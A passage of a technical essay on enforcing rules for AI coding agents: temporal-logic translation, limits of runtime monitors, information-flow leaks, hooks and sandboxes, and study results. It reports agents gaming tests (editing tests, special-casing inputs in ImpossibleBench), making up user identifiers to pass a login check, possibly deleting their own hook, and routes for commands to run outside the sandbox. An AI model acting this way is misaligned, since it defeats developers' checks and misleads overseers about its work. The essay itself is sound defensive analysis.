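| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translation back into English | formulas that clearly mean something else | formulas whose English resembles the original |
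| Example sessions | wrong verdicts on those sessions | wrong verdicts on other sessions |
| Independent candidates that must agree | one-off mistakes | mistakes that the candidates share |
| Deliberately broken code or sessions | checks that fail to fire | false blocks |

Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English with fixed templates and ask the user to confirm the result. This is safer than having a model explain its own formula, because the model may describe the intended rule rather than the formula it wrote. But the templates would translate the literal formula for R2 as roughly "always, if the build fails, then tests do not run". Most developers would approve that, even though the formula allows the agent to run the tests one call later.

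Session A exposes this mistake, because the formula allows a session that the developer wants to block. Example sessions are also easier to judge than formulas for someone who doesn't know temporal logic. But they can't prove that a formula is right. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that for most fragments of LTL on finite traces, no finite set of examples singles out one formula. Suppose the longest example for R1 has 100 calls. The formulas "never run `npm run compile`" and "never run it in the first 1,000 calls" then give the same result on every example. A longer example can rule out the second formula, but not a version with a high enough limit.

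This matters less if the developer has a short list of plausible readings, since nobody is likely to write a rule that expires after 1,000 calls. Any two formulas with different meanings disagree on at least one session. A developer choosing among four formulas therefore needs at most three well-chosen sessions to find the right one, provided it is on the list. Sessions A, B and C are enough for R2 because each of its formulas gives a different combination of verdicts on them.

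Several candidate translations can supply that list. If they disagree, a program can search for a session that one accepts and another rejects, then ask the developer which verdict is right. This is more informative than a majority vote, because models often share a misreading. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the first attempt but was the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same rule in different ways. The candidates and the tests also need to be independent. In Voria and colleagues' pipeline, one model used the same description to write both the scripts and the commits that tested them, so a mistake in the description could affect both.

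Breaking a rule on purpose is the best defence against vacuous passes. For R2, a developer can take a compliant session, insert a test run right after a failed build and confirm that the gate blocks it. For R3, the developer can add a database import to a UI file. A gate that blocks everything would pass these tests, so they should include compliant sessions too. The tests also cover only the kinds of violation that somebody thought of. If every broken session uses `npm test`, a gate that ignores `yarn test` can still pass.

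Using all four safeguards makes a wrong translation much less likely, but it doesn't prove the translation correct. Software can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but this shows that a translation is correct only if one of them is already known to express the developer's intention. That intention exists only in an English sentence and the developer's mind, and it may be incomplete. For example, someone who writes R2 may never have thought about session C, so the reviewer has to make a new decision about whether an unchecked edit should block the tests.

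ContextCov stores each check's code with the original sentence, its headings and the model's rewritten version, so a reviewer can compare them. If the record also included the example sessions and their approved verdicts, the harness could rerun the sessions whenever someone edits the instruction or regenerates the check, and show which verdicts have changed.

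## What runtime checks cannot enforce

A developer can correctly translate a prohibition into a rule that no gate can enforce. A gate can block a call but usually can't undo one, and it has access only to the current session. Computer scientists have worked out the consequences of such limits for ordinary programs, and most of their results carry over to coding agents.

### Monitors that can only stop a run

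Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor doesn't know what the program would do later or what it would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees a single run, so the policy has to accept or reject each run on its own.
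- The program might stop after any step. If a run breaks the policy at that point, the monitor has to prevent it, even if a later step would have put things right.
- The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every violating run needs a finite beginning that already breaks the policy.

A rule might require that every file the agent edits eventually be formatted. Right after an edit, the file is unformatted, and the session could end there. To enforce this rule, a monitor that can only stop the agent would have to stop it before the first edit, so the agent could never comply by editing and then formatting.

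Runtime checks cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A similar rule for a coding agent would be "never leave the staging server down for more than five minutes". The deadline makes this a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing, and stopping the agent may only prolong the outage. If the rule counted the agent's steps instead of minutes, the monitor could enforce it by ending the session before the limit, though the server would still be down.

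In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that the original conditions were necessary but not sufficient. They credit Viswanathan with a further condition, that a program must be able to decide whether any finite run breaks the policy. They added two more about the monitor's response.

A runtime monitor can't enforce a policy if its only response to a violation also breaks that policy. Suppose the rule is "never end the session without running the tests", and the monitor can only respond to a violation by ending the session. If the agent tries to finish without running the tests, the monitor can't do anything that complies with the rule.

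The monitor must also respond in time. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to someone else, so the program must never use it again. If the monitor can't block later use, it has to determine at the time of the signal whether any later use is possible, which is as hard as the halting problem.

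A coding agent could easily start a background script that writes to a shared test database, then report that it has finished with the database. If the harness can't stop the script, it can't guarantee that the report is true. A better design gives each agent its own database password and revokes it after the report, so the harness can block later writes without predicting them.

### Holding actions back

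A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can delay an action by suppressing it, then inserting it after the automaton has received more of the program's actions.

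Ligatti and colleagues require enforcement to be sound and transparent. Sound enforcement ensures that the actions that take effect always satisfy the policy, and transparent enforcement preserves the meaning of any run that already satisfies it. They proved that edit automata can meet both requirements for a class of properties that includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

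One such property is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It isn't a safety property, because a confirmation could always come next. An edit automaton can enforce it as follows:

| The program's action | What takes effect | What the monitor holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. pay | nothing | pay |
| 2. confirm | pay, confirm | nothing |
| 3. pay | nothing | pay |

If the program stops after its third action, the second payment never happens, so every payment made has a confirmation. The program's compliant actions still happen in their original order, but later.

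### What a gate can enforce when effects are irreversible

Many tool calls don't allow this kind of delay. An agent that makes a payment usually waits for the result before it continues, and once the payment has gone through, the harness can't withdraw it. Ray proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce under these conditions. The theorem has five premises:

- **Irreversible effects.** The gate rules on each action before it happens. It can't postpone an action or take back one that it has allowed.
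- **No violations.** Whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix.
- **No interference with compliant runs.** If the agent's proposed actions satisfy the policy, the gate doesn't block or change any of them.
- **Fixed predicates.** The gate receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the current action and the history.
- **Harmless refusals.** Blocking an action has no effect on the outside world.

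Under these premises, a gate can enforce a policy that permits at least one trace if and only if the policy is a safety property and a program can decide, using the available predicates, whether a finite trace contains a bad prefix.

If both are true, the gate simply refuses each action that would complete a bad prefix. The other direction takes a few more steps:

1. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Some infinite trace x then violates the policy without containing a bad prefix.
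2. An agent proposes the actions of x one at a time.
3. At every step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some compliant trace. The gate can't tell which trace it is seeing, and it must not interfere with the compliant one, so it allows the action.
4. The gate therefore allows all of x, which violates the policy. This contradicts the assumption that the gate enforces it.

Ray illustrates this with the payment rule. The gate has to allow the payment when an agent pays and then confirms. An agent that pays and never confirms starts with the same action, so the gate has to allow that payment too. Letting the gate choose at random or replace an action with a different one doesn't help.

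A team can still get useful protection by replacing a rule that runtime checks can't enforce with a similar one that they can. Suppose the rule is "every deployment is eventually followed by a smoke test", a quick check that the deployed program works. The team could instead forbid a new deployment while the previous one is untested. The new rule is a safety property, but it blocks an agent from deploying twice and then testing both deployments, which the original rule permits. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the last deployment.

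The premise about predicates is least realistic for rules such as R5, which need a judgment about meaning. When a model makes that judgment, the statistical limits on false blocks and misses apply to the gate, even if the formula is a safety property. The premise about refusals also leaves out the time lost to a block and what the agent tries next.

### Keeping work in a branch until merge

Coding agents are often easier to control than agents that make payments because much of their work is editing files, which they can do in a branch or sandbox. The edits don't affect the main version of the project until someone merges them, so the branch or sandbox provides the buffer that an ordinary gate lacks.

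The requirement "every new function eventually gets a test" is a liveness property when applied to single edits, and no gate can enforce it. When applied to merges, it becomes the safety property "never merge a branch that contains a new function without a test". The gate can allow every edit, in any order, and refuse the merge until the tests exist.

Checking the agent's final message achieves something similar, but a crash before that message can leave unfinished work in the developer's files, whereas a crash before the merge leaves it in the branch.

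A branch doesn't hold back every effect:

| Action | What a branch or sandbox holds back |
|---|---|
| Edit a source file | the change to the main version |
| Commit a password locally | the disclosure, as long as nobody else receives the commit |
| Push that commit to a shared server | nothing, because other people can now read it |
| Send data to another service | nothing, unless the sandbox blocks the connection |
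| Run `npm run compile` (R1) | changes to files, but not the time spent compiling |

Pushing a branch can also start automated jobs that may use real credentials or contact other services. R4 therefore needs a check before the push, even if the team reviews everything again at the merge.

Delaying a call works best when the agent doesn't need its result. A harness can hold an email until the merge, but not a database query whose answer the agent needs to write the next line of code. It could instead run the query on a copy of the database, much as Tether runs commands on a copy of the file system.

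Even when nothing leaves the branch before the merge, the gate has to check the merged result as well as the branch. Suppose R3 covers indirect imports, and a UI file already imports `shared/format.ts`. One agent's branch makes `format.ts` import `shared/settings.ts`, and another's makes `settings.ts` import `db/client.ts`. Each branch complies with R3, and the edits don't conflict because they change different files. But once both branches are merged, the UI file indirectly imports `db/client.ts`. To prevent this, the harness can process merges one at a time and check each combined version before accepting it.

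Waiting until the merge to check for a forbidden import can also waste work, because an agent that adds the import early may build many other files around it before the check fails. If the team never needs the import, even temporarily, blocking it immediately avoids this waste.

### Policies that are easier to enforce than to analyse

A gate may be able to enforce a policy even when no tool can determine basic facts about it, such as whether it can ever block anything. Developers would want to know this because a policy that never blocks anything probably contains a mistake. Cedar's tools can look for rules that no request could trigger, but Cedar rules don't keep a record of earlier requests.

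Ray proves that the question is undecidable for a policy language with two unlimited counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A team might use these counters to track how many servers an agent has started but not stopped, and how many files it has locked but not unlocked. The rule "never merge while either counter is above zero" is easy to analyse, but no algorithm can analyse every policy that the language can express.

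The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer that Marvin Minsky showed can carry out any computation. Each of its instructions either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero, subtracting one if it isn't. The proof turns any such machine M into a policy:

1. The policy's state records M's current instruction and the values of its two counters.
2. Each time the agent performs an action called `tick`, the policy carries out one instruction of M.
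3. If M halts, the policy enters its bad state.

This policy forbids something if and only if M eventually halts. A tool that could always determine whether a policy forbids anything would therefore solve the halting problem.

Enforcing the same policy is easy because the gate only has to check the next step, whereas the tool has to check every sequence of steps, however long. At each `tick`, the gate computes the result of one instruction and refuses the action if that result is the bad state.

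Ray also describes a more limited language in which the question is in PSPACE. This means that a program can answer it using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the policy, though it may need exponential time. The language has these restrictions:

- Counters can only go up.
- A test can compare one counter, or a counter plus an amount in the current action, with a fixed number. It can't compare two counters.
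- If the policy keeps a separate count for each item, such as each branch, an action on one item can only read and change that item's count.
- Separate parts of the policy can't refer to each other's state.

For example, a team could limit the agent to three force pushes per branch. A force push overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. To analyse this rule, a program needs only the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3", because a count above 3 never comes back down. It also needs to consider only one branch, because the branches don't affect each other. If the agent can exceed the limit on some branch, it can do so without pushing to any other. The gate may have to store counts for thousands of branches, but looking up the right one is fast.

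The same language can express spending caps, daily quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access". R1 and R2 don't need counters. A time-based quota also needs a clock that the agent can't change.

The ban on comparing counters is necessary because comparing them can bring back the undecidable case. If a policy counts started and stopped servers separately, both counters only go up, but testing whether they are equal also tests whether the number of running servers is zero. A team that needs to count down can instead set a maximum for each counter, such as 100 running servers. The policy then has a finite number of states, and a program can examine them all.

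### Outputs that must not depend on a secret

Read literally, R4 is a safety property, because writing a credential to a log or commit completes the violation. But a log can reveal something about a credential without containing any part of it. Under a stronger reading, nothing in a log or commit may depend on the credential's value.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a project's database settings and log the outcome. The following two runs have the same task and the same files, apart from the password:

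| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Password | `tulip42` | `tulip%42` |
| Log entry | "Settings valid" | "Settings valid, URL encoding applied" |

Each log entry looks harmless on its own, and an agent might write either one whatever the password was. Comparing the two runs shows that the entry depends on the password. Anyone who knows this can tell from the entry in run B that the password contains a character that needs encoding. This leak is small, but many like it can reveal the whole password. There are about 2^56.4 passwords of 12 lowercase letters, so 57 well-chosen yes-or-no entries are enough to identify one.

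The strong version of R4 is not a property of single runs, as Schneider had already noted about information flow in general. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named such requirements hyperproperties and developed a theory of them. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it accepts or rejects the whole set of traces a system could produce.

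A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation has a proof consisting of at most k finite traces. An ordinary safety property needs only one. The strong version of R4 is 2-safety, because it takes two runs to show that the output depends on the credential. It requires the following for every pair of traces t and t′ that the system can produce:

if public(t) = public(t′), then output(t) = output(t′)

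Here public(t) is all of the run's inputs except the credential, and output(t) is what the run writes to logs and commits. LTL can't express this condition because an LTL formula refers to one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers such as "for all traces π and π′" so that a formula can compare traces.

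A gate can even cause a violation of such a rule. This can't happen with safety properties because, as Schneider points out, removing some of a system's possible runs never violates one. Suppose a program logs the line `apple orchid rose` in every run, and the harness redacts the password wherever it appears. If the password is `orchid`, the log shows `apple *** rose`. Redaction makes the line depend on the password, so a reader who knows the original line can work out the password.

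### Why watching one run is not enough

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a monitor that looks at each run separately and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of a rule like this. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace t, and imagine a system that can produce only t. The system satisfies the rule, because the only comparison is between t and itself.
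2. If the monitor raised an alarm on t, it would therefore raise a false alarm on this system.
3. This is true of every trace, so a monitor without false alarms never raises an alarm at all.

The result holds however the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable model wouldn't help. It does depend on the proof's definition of a false alarm, which is an alarm on any trace that a conceivable compliant system could have produced, even a system that nobody would build. The theorem leaves open whether a monitor could catch most real leaks with only a few false alarms. It shows that the monitor can't avoid false alarms completely, and that its success depends on guessing how the agent would behave in other runs.

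The theorem also assumes that the monitor can't find out what would happen with a different secret. For a small program, an analyser can often work this out from the code. Working it out from a language model's code and weights is impractical, but a harness could run the agent again with a different secret and compare the results.

The rule forbids something only if the agent has some freedom in what it discloses. Pandey and colleagues use the example of an assistant that may tell coworkers when a user is free but not why the user is busy. They define such a policy with two functions. D picks out the part of the sensitive information that may affect the output, here the times the user is free. α picks out the part of the output that matters, such as the times the assistant offers. Two runs with the same public inputs and the same value of D must have the same value of α.

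The theorem applies only if two possible runs can agree on the public inputs and D but differ in α. If no such pair exists, no system can break the rule, so a monitor has nothing to detect. This would happen, for example, if α ignored the whole output.

R4 needs similar choices. A useful log has to record whether a database connection succeeded, which depends on whether the password is correct. Without an exception for that fact, the strong version of R4 would forbid the program from reporting a failed login. D should therefore include the outcome of the connection, and α should probably ignore details such as timestamps. If the team chooses D or α badly, the rule will forbid useful messages or permit leaks.

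Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on a pair of scheduling runs in which the user was free at the same times. The assistant offered slot 10 when the hidden reason for a busy slot was an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it was a confidential interview, so the choice of slot leaked the reason. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but also in one of 30 trials with a harmless version. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

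The judges predictably failed on single actions, since no single action was wrong. Most of the models could compare the two runs when given both, which is the more useful finding.

Comparing two runs is less conclusive when the agent behaves partly at random, as most language models do. The agent might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another even if the hidden reason has no influence. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent, but repeated runs can still provide statistical evidence. They found no leaks in 80 scheduling sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests a rate below about 3.7%. An early analysis appeared to find one leak because the software had, in effect, used the wrong α. It counted a word that varied between runs, although the assistant offered the same times in both conditions.

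Some violations that are invisible in single actions can be detected without comparing runs. In 22 of 60 sessions in another experiment, an agent running Qwen3-30B disclosed more calendar information in total than the user had agreed to, although each of its actions was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 sessions. A guard that tracked the total prevented all such violations and blocked nothing in 60 harmless sessions. A limit on total disclosure is an ordinary safety property, so a gate with memory can enforce it, as it can R2.

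### Tracking labelled data

A gate that can observe only one run can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property. Taint tracking does this by labelling the credential and copying the label to every value computed from it. The gate then blocks any write of a labelled value to a log or commit. Tether does the same with files, and static analysis with variables in source code.

The following code contains two leaks, and basic tracking catches only the first:

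```
log(password.slice(0, 3));

if (password.includes("%")) {
  log("URL encoding applied");
}
```

The first line copies part of the password, so the copied text carries a label. The message inside the `if` is fixed text and has no label, but its presence or absence reveals something about the password. This is called an implicit flow. To cover implicit flows, the tracker has to label everything that depends on the outcome of the test, which may include much of the program.

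The problem is worse for the agent itself, because once a credential is in the model's prompt, anything the model writes afterwards could depend on it, and the harness cannot reliably tell which parts do. To avoid missing anything, a tracker must therefore label all of the model's later output. This turns R4 into Schneider's example rule, "no Send after FileRead". A two-state gate can enforce this rule by preventing the agent from committing, logging or sending anything for the rest of the session after it has read a credential.

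That rule prevents the leak but also blocks most of the agent's useful work. Pandey and colleagues say that tracking implicit flows this way would reject nearly every disclosure after the agent has read protected information, though they did not measure this effect. Fides, a system that tracks labelled data in agents, avoids the problem by covering only explicit flows, so it can miss leaks like the one inside the `if`.

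It is often better to keep the credential from the agent. Hamlen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program must behave exactly as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to decide whether the program would have behaved the same way without the file. But a system can enforce it by rewriting the program so that directory listings omit the file. The rewritten program can no longer react to the file, and its behavior is unchanged if it would have ignored the file anyway.

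For R4, the harness could show the agent a copy of the settings file with a placeholder instead of the password. The agent would then receive the same input in runs A and B, so its output couldn't depend on which password the file contains. The agent also couldn't discover that one of the passwords needs URL encoding. If the task requires that fact, the developer has to release it deliberately.

The harness also has to control what the agent sees when it runs the program with the real password. An error message might quote the password, and even a harmless-looking result might depend on it. If the harness returns only whether the connection succeeded, the agent learns only the one fact that D permits, provided it can't change what counts as success. Otherwise the agent could write a test that succeeds only if the password contains a certain letter, and learn more from each run.

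An agent that never sees a password can still write the code with the two leaks, so the finished program needs its own check.

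## Dividing the work between harness and model

If the harness never shows the agent a password, the model can't repeat it, however poor its judgment. But the harness can rarely enforce a prohibition by itself. Most rules need both a check that blocks clear violations and a model that can still finish the task without breaking the rule.

### Four questions about a rule

Four questions help a developer decide how much of a rule to enforce:

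- Is the predicate exact? If so, the harness can enforce the rule without relying on any model's opinion.
- Can someone undo the effect? If so, a check after the event may be enough.
- What does a false block cost? A gate can afford to be strict if the agent has an easy alternative.
- Does the rule have exceptions that nobody wrote down? A program applies the rule as written, so it also blocks actions the developer would have allowed.

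For the five example rules, the answers are roughly as follows:

| Rule | Exact test | Effect reversible | Cost of a false block | Possible unstated exception | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (`npm run compile`) | yes | only time is lost | low | the background compile task has crashed | the harness denies the command, and a person can approve an exception |
| R2 (tests and compilation errors) | yes, with memory | only time is lost | low | the errors are in an unrelated part of the repository | the harness blocks the test run, and the model repairs the build |
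| R3 (UI and database layers) | yes, once the team has defined "import from" | yes, until the merge | low at the merge, higher during a large change | the import only supplies types | the harness checks the imports, and the model finds another design |
| R4 (credentials) | only for known credentials | no, once they leave the machine | moderate | documentation needs a sample key | the harness hides and blocks known credentials, and a model or person judges unfamiliar strings |
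| R5 (storage keys) | no | yes, until the merge | high | a migration has to rename old keys | the model follows the rule, and a reviewer decides at the merge |

The exception for R3 arises because TypeScript's compiler removes imports that only supply types, so the compiled UI code doesn't depend on the database module. Some teams would allow such an import, and they can add the exception to the check. R5's exceptions are harder to add because they depend on what the code is for.

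If a predicate is not exact, the gate has to act on a probability. Let p be the chance that an action is a violation, b the cost of a false block and m the cost of a missed violation. Blocking costs (1 − p)b on average and allowing costs pm, so blocking is cheaper when

p > b / (b + m)

Suppose replacing a leaked key takes ten hours and dealing with a false block takes one minute. The gate should then block any string with more than about a 0.17% chance of being a key, so R4 justifies many false blocks. For R5, if a violation takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and a false block takes five, the threshold is 33%, so a warning is often enough.

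The hardest rules have a judged predicate and cover an irreversible action, such as a rule against pushing a file that contains an unfamiliar string. A team can replace such a rule with a broader, exact one, such as a ban on all pushes by the agent, or have a person approve each push.

### How many rules ordinary code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the written policies of three benchmarks to see how many requirements code could enforce. The agents were an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. After excluding sentences that only gave information and requirements that no agent could fulfil, they had 126 requirements left. They judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%), using six methods:

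| Method | Example for the airline agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to the user |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the user to confirm |
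| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |

API validation alone was enough for about two-thirds of the enforceable requirements. Only five needed temporal logic or information-flow control. Rules like R1 are therefore far more common in these policies than rules like R2.

The other 33 requirements fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral, and some forbade the agent to make up information. Others left the meaning of a term to common sense, such as what counts as an "explicit" request for compensation. The rest prescribed a procedure, such as asking for the user's details before the details of the trip. A temporal formula can easily express that order, but code can't reliably recognize the events, because they are questions in a conversation.

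Rewording can make some of these requirements enforceable. The airline's policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that rule, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who asks for "some money back". A developer should estimate how much harm these false blocks would do before adopting the rule.

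The 74% depends heavily on the medical policy, which a language model wrote because the benchmark had none. That policy accounts for 23 of the 33 requirements that code couldn't enforce. In the other two policies, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86%).

Neither figure applies directly to coding agents. The airline's agent has a few tools with labelled arguments, whereas a coding agent usually has a shell. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. They count Claude Code as a general-purpose agent, and among the 55 benchmarks for such agents they found none with checkable rules that apply across tasks. A team can make its agent more like the airline's by replacing the shell with narrow tools. For example, if the agent can run tests only through a tool called `run_tests`, the gate for R2 doesn't have to recognize test runs in shell commands.

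Hong and colleagues then ran the three agents with and without code that enforced the requirements. The full policy was in the prompt in both conditions.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
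| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o but still broke a rule in at least a fifth of runs. When users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, the share rose to 62%. Enforcement makes violations of the coded rules impossible by design, so the researchers didn't measure them. The airline agent's gains in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, but the other two agents' gains are probably real. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message gives the agent a chance to correct a mistake instead of finishing with the wrong result.

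*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, offers less encouraging evidence. It rates runtime monitoring as the most mature kind of enforcement. But in one customer-service study it describes, a gate stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, and in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents tried other unsafe actions, and some made up user identifiers to get past the login check. No other study in the review tests this result, and the review gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main claims.

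The airline's code may also be vulnerable to made-up identifiers. Its ownership check compares the ticket's owner with a user ID that the agent supplies, so it could pass if the agent supplied the wrong ID. A gate should get facts like the user's identity from a source the model can't alter, such as the login session. Similarly, a gate for "never delete without approval" should read the approval from the user's input, not from the agent's account of it.

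### Places for a check

The earliest time to check an action is while the model is still writing the call, as Agent-C does. Dantas and colleagues note that GPT-5 completed more tasks with Agent-C (70.6%) than without it (66.1%) because the system has the model write a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one.

Most teams use a commercial harness and can check a call only once it is complete. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* presents hooks as a way to make sure that certain actions always happen without relying on the model. But a hook is a program that can fail, and in that case Claude Code usually lets the call continue to the ordinary permission rules. As of November 2026, the outcomes for a PreToolUse hook that runs a command were as follows:

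| What the hook does | Default result | Result with `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | blocked | blocked |
| Exits with code 1 and prints no decision | continues | blocked |
| Runs out of time | continues | blocked |
| Can't start because its path is wrong | continues | blocked |

Programs conventionally exit with code 1 to report an error, so a developer could easily write a hook that detects violations without blocking any of them. Anthropic suggests testing the stricter setting by asking for a harmless command such as `ls` while the script is missing, which Claude Code should then block. A team should also test the working hook with a command it's meant to block.

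A hook can have a filter that limits which commands it examines. Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a firm allow or deny, so a deny rule suits R1. R2 needs a hook because a permission rule doesn't store information about the last build. That hook should examine every shell command, without a filter.

Codex's hooks work similarly, but OpenAI documented several gaps as of May 2026. A PreToolUse hook could check simple shell commands, file edits made with Codex's patch tool, and calls to MCP tools, which add-on servers provide. It couldn't check web searches or some more complex shell calls. If a hook returned the decision "ask", which Codex didn't support, Codex reported an error and ran the call anyway. A team that moves a hook from Claude Code to Codex should therefore test every decision the hook can return.

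The hook's settings need protection too. Claude Code normally applies edits to these settings during the session, so an agent that can write to the settings file could remove its own check. Codex skips a new or changed hook until someone has reviewed it, which leaves the rule unenforced in the meantime. In both tools, administrators can install managed hooks that users can't turn off in their own settings.

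A test on a command's text can miss other ways to produce the same effect, so limiting the effect itself is stronger. Slides from UT Austin draw a related distinction between what an agent can touch and when it must ask. The operating system can enforce limits on what the agent touches, even when the agent is wrong about what a command does.

Claude Code's sandbox applies such limits to shell commands and every program they start. By default, these commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, and can connect only to approved network domains. For R4, a developer can list credential files, which the sandbox prevents commands from reading, and environment variables, which it removes.

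As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, and it doesn't cover Claude Code's own file tools, hooks or MCP servers. The sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. A deny rule for reading is better because it stops the Read tool, and Claude Code also uses such rules when it sets up the sandbox.

Two more defaults can let commands run outside the sandbox, which matters if a team needs a guarantee. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and an existing allow rule can approve that without asking the user. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. A team can turn off the first behaviour with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting and the second with `failIfUnavailable`.

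A check before each commit can examine the complete change, whichever tool wrote the files, so it suits R3 and the search for known credentials. Git runs such checks on the developer's machine, where anyone who can commit can also skip them. The server should therefore repeat any check that matters. The last convenient place to run checks is at the merge, where the team can check the combined version on a machine the agent doesn't control and a reviewer can compare the change with its purpose, as R5 requires.

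Claude Code also runs a hook when the agent tries to finish. If the hook exits with code 2, the agent has to continue, so a developer can use it to enforce rules such as "never forget to run the tests". But setting `onFailure` to `"block"` has no effect on this hook, because the agent can't repair a hook that won't run, so the server should check such rules as well.

### Telling agents not to edit tests

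"Do not modify the tests" is a common prohibition because an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test. The predicate is exact, and the harness can enforce it by making the test files read-only. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared read-only test files with only telling the agent not to modify them in *ImpossibleBench*.

In one study, researchers changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In a simple example, the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the specification when the two conflicted, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The tasks were small programming puzzles and real issues from SWE-bench.

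GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%, although the instructions forbade changing the tests. When a single test had the wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, and the agents still solved ordinary tasks about as well as before. It helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, because the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that checked for the tested input and returned the expected answer. Such code obeys the ban on editing tests but defeats its purpose, and file permissions can't prevent it.

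Completely hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, because an agent can't tailor its code to a test it can't read. But agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A possible compromise is to let the agent read some tests and hide the others until the merge.

The rest of the prompt also made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the puzzles, all with the same ban in capital letters. GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with one of the looser prompts and in 1% with the strictest, which told the model to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, a similar change reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

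Giving the agent a formal way to end the task and report a problem to a person worked better. GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1 improved much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced these models, so current rates may be very different. Still, the results suggest that a gate's message should give the agent a way to report that it can't finish the task within the rules.

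### One specification as gate and reward

Instead of only blocking violations, a developer can train the model to commit fewer of them. AgentLTL, the temporal rule language that Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, supports both. It gives each constraint a weight and scores a trace as

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)

A gate can apply the constraints before each call, and training can use C as a reward. Liveness constraints, such as "eventually cite a source", can only be checked at the end.

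Elkoussy and Perez tested the gate with seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, using artificial tools that did simple arithmetic. One version blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed it if the model repeated exactly the same call. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of one constraint. The table shows the average score in each condition:

| Model | No gate | Warning gate | Stricter gate |
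|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
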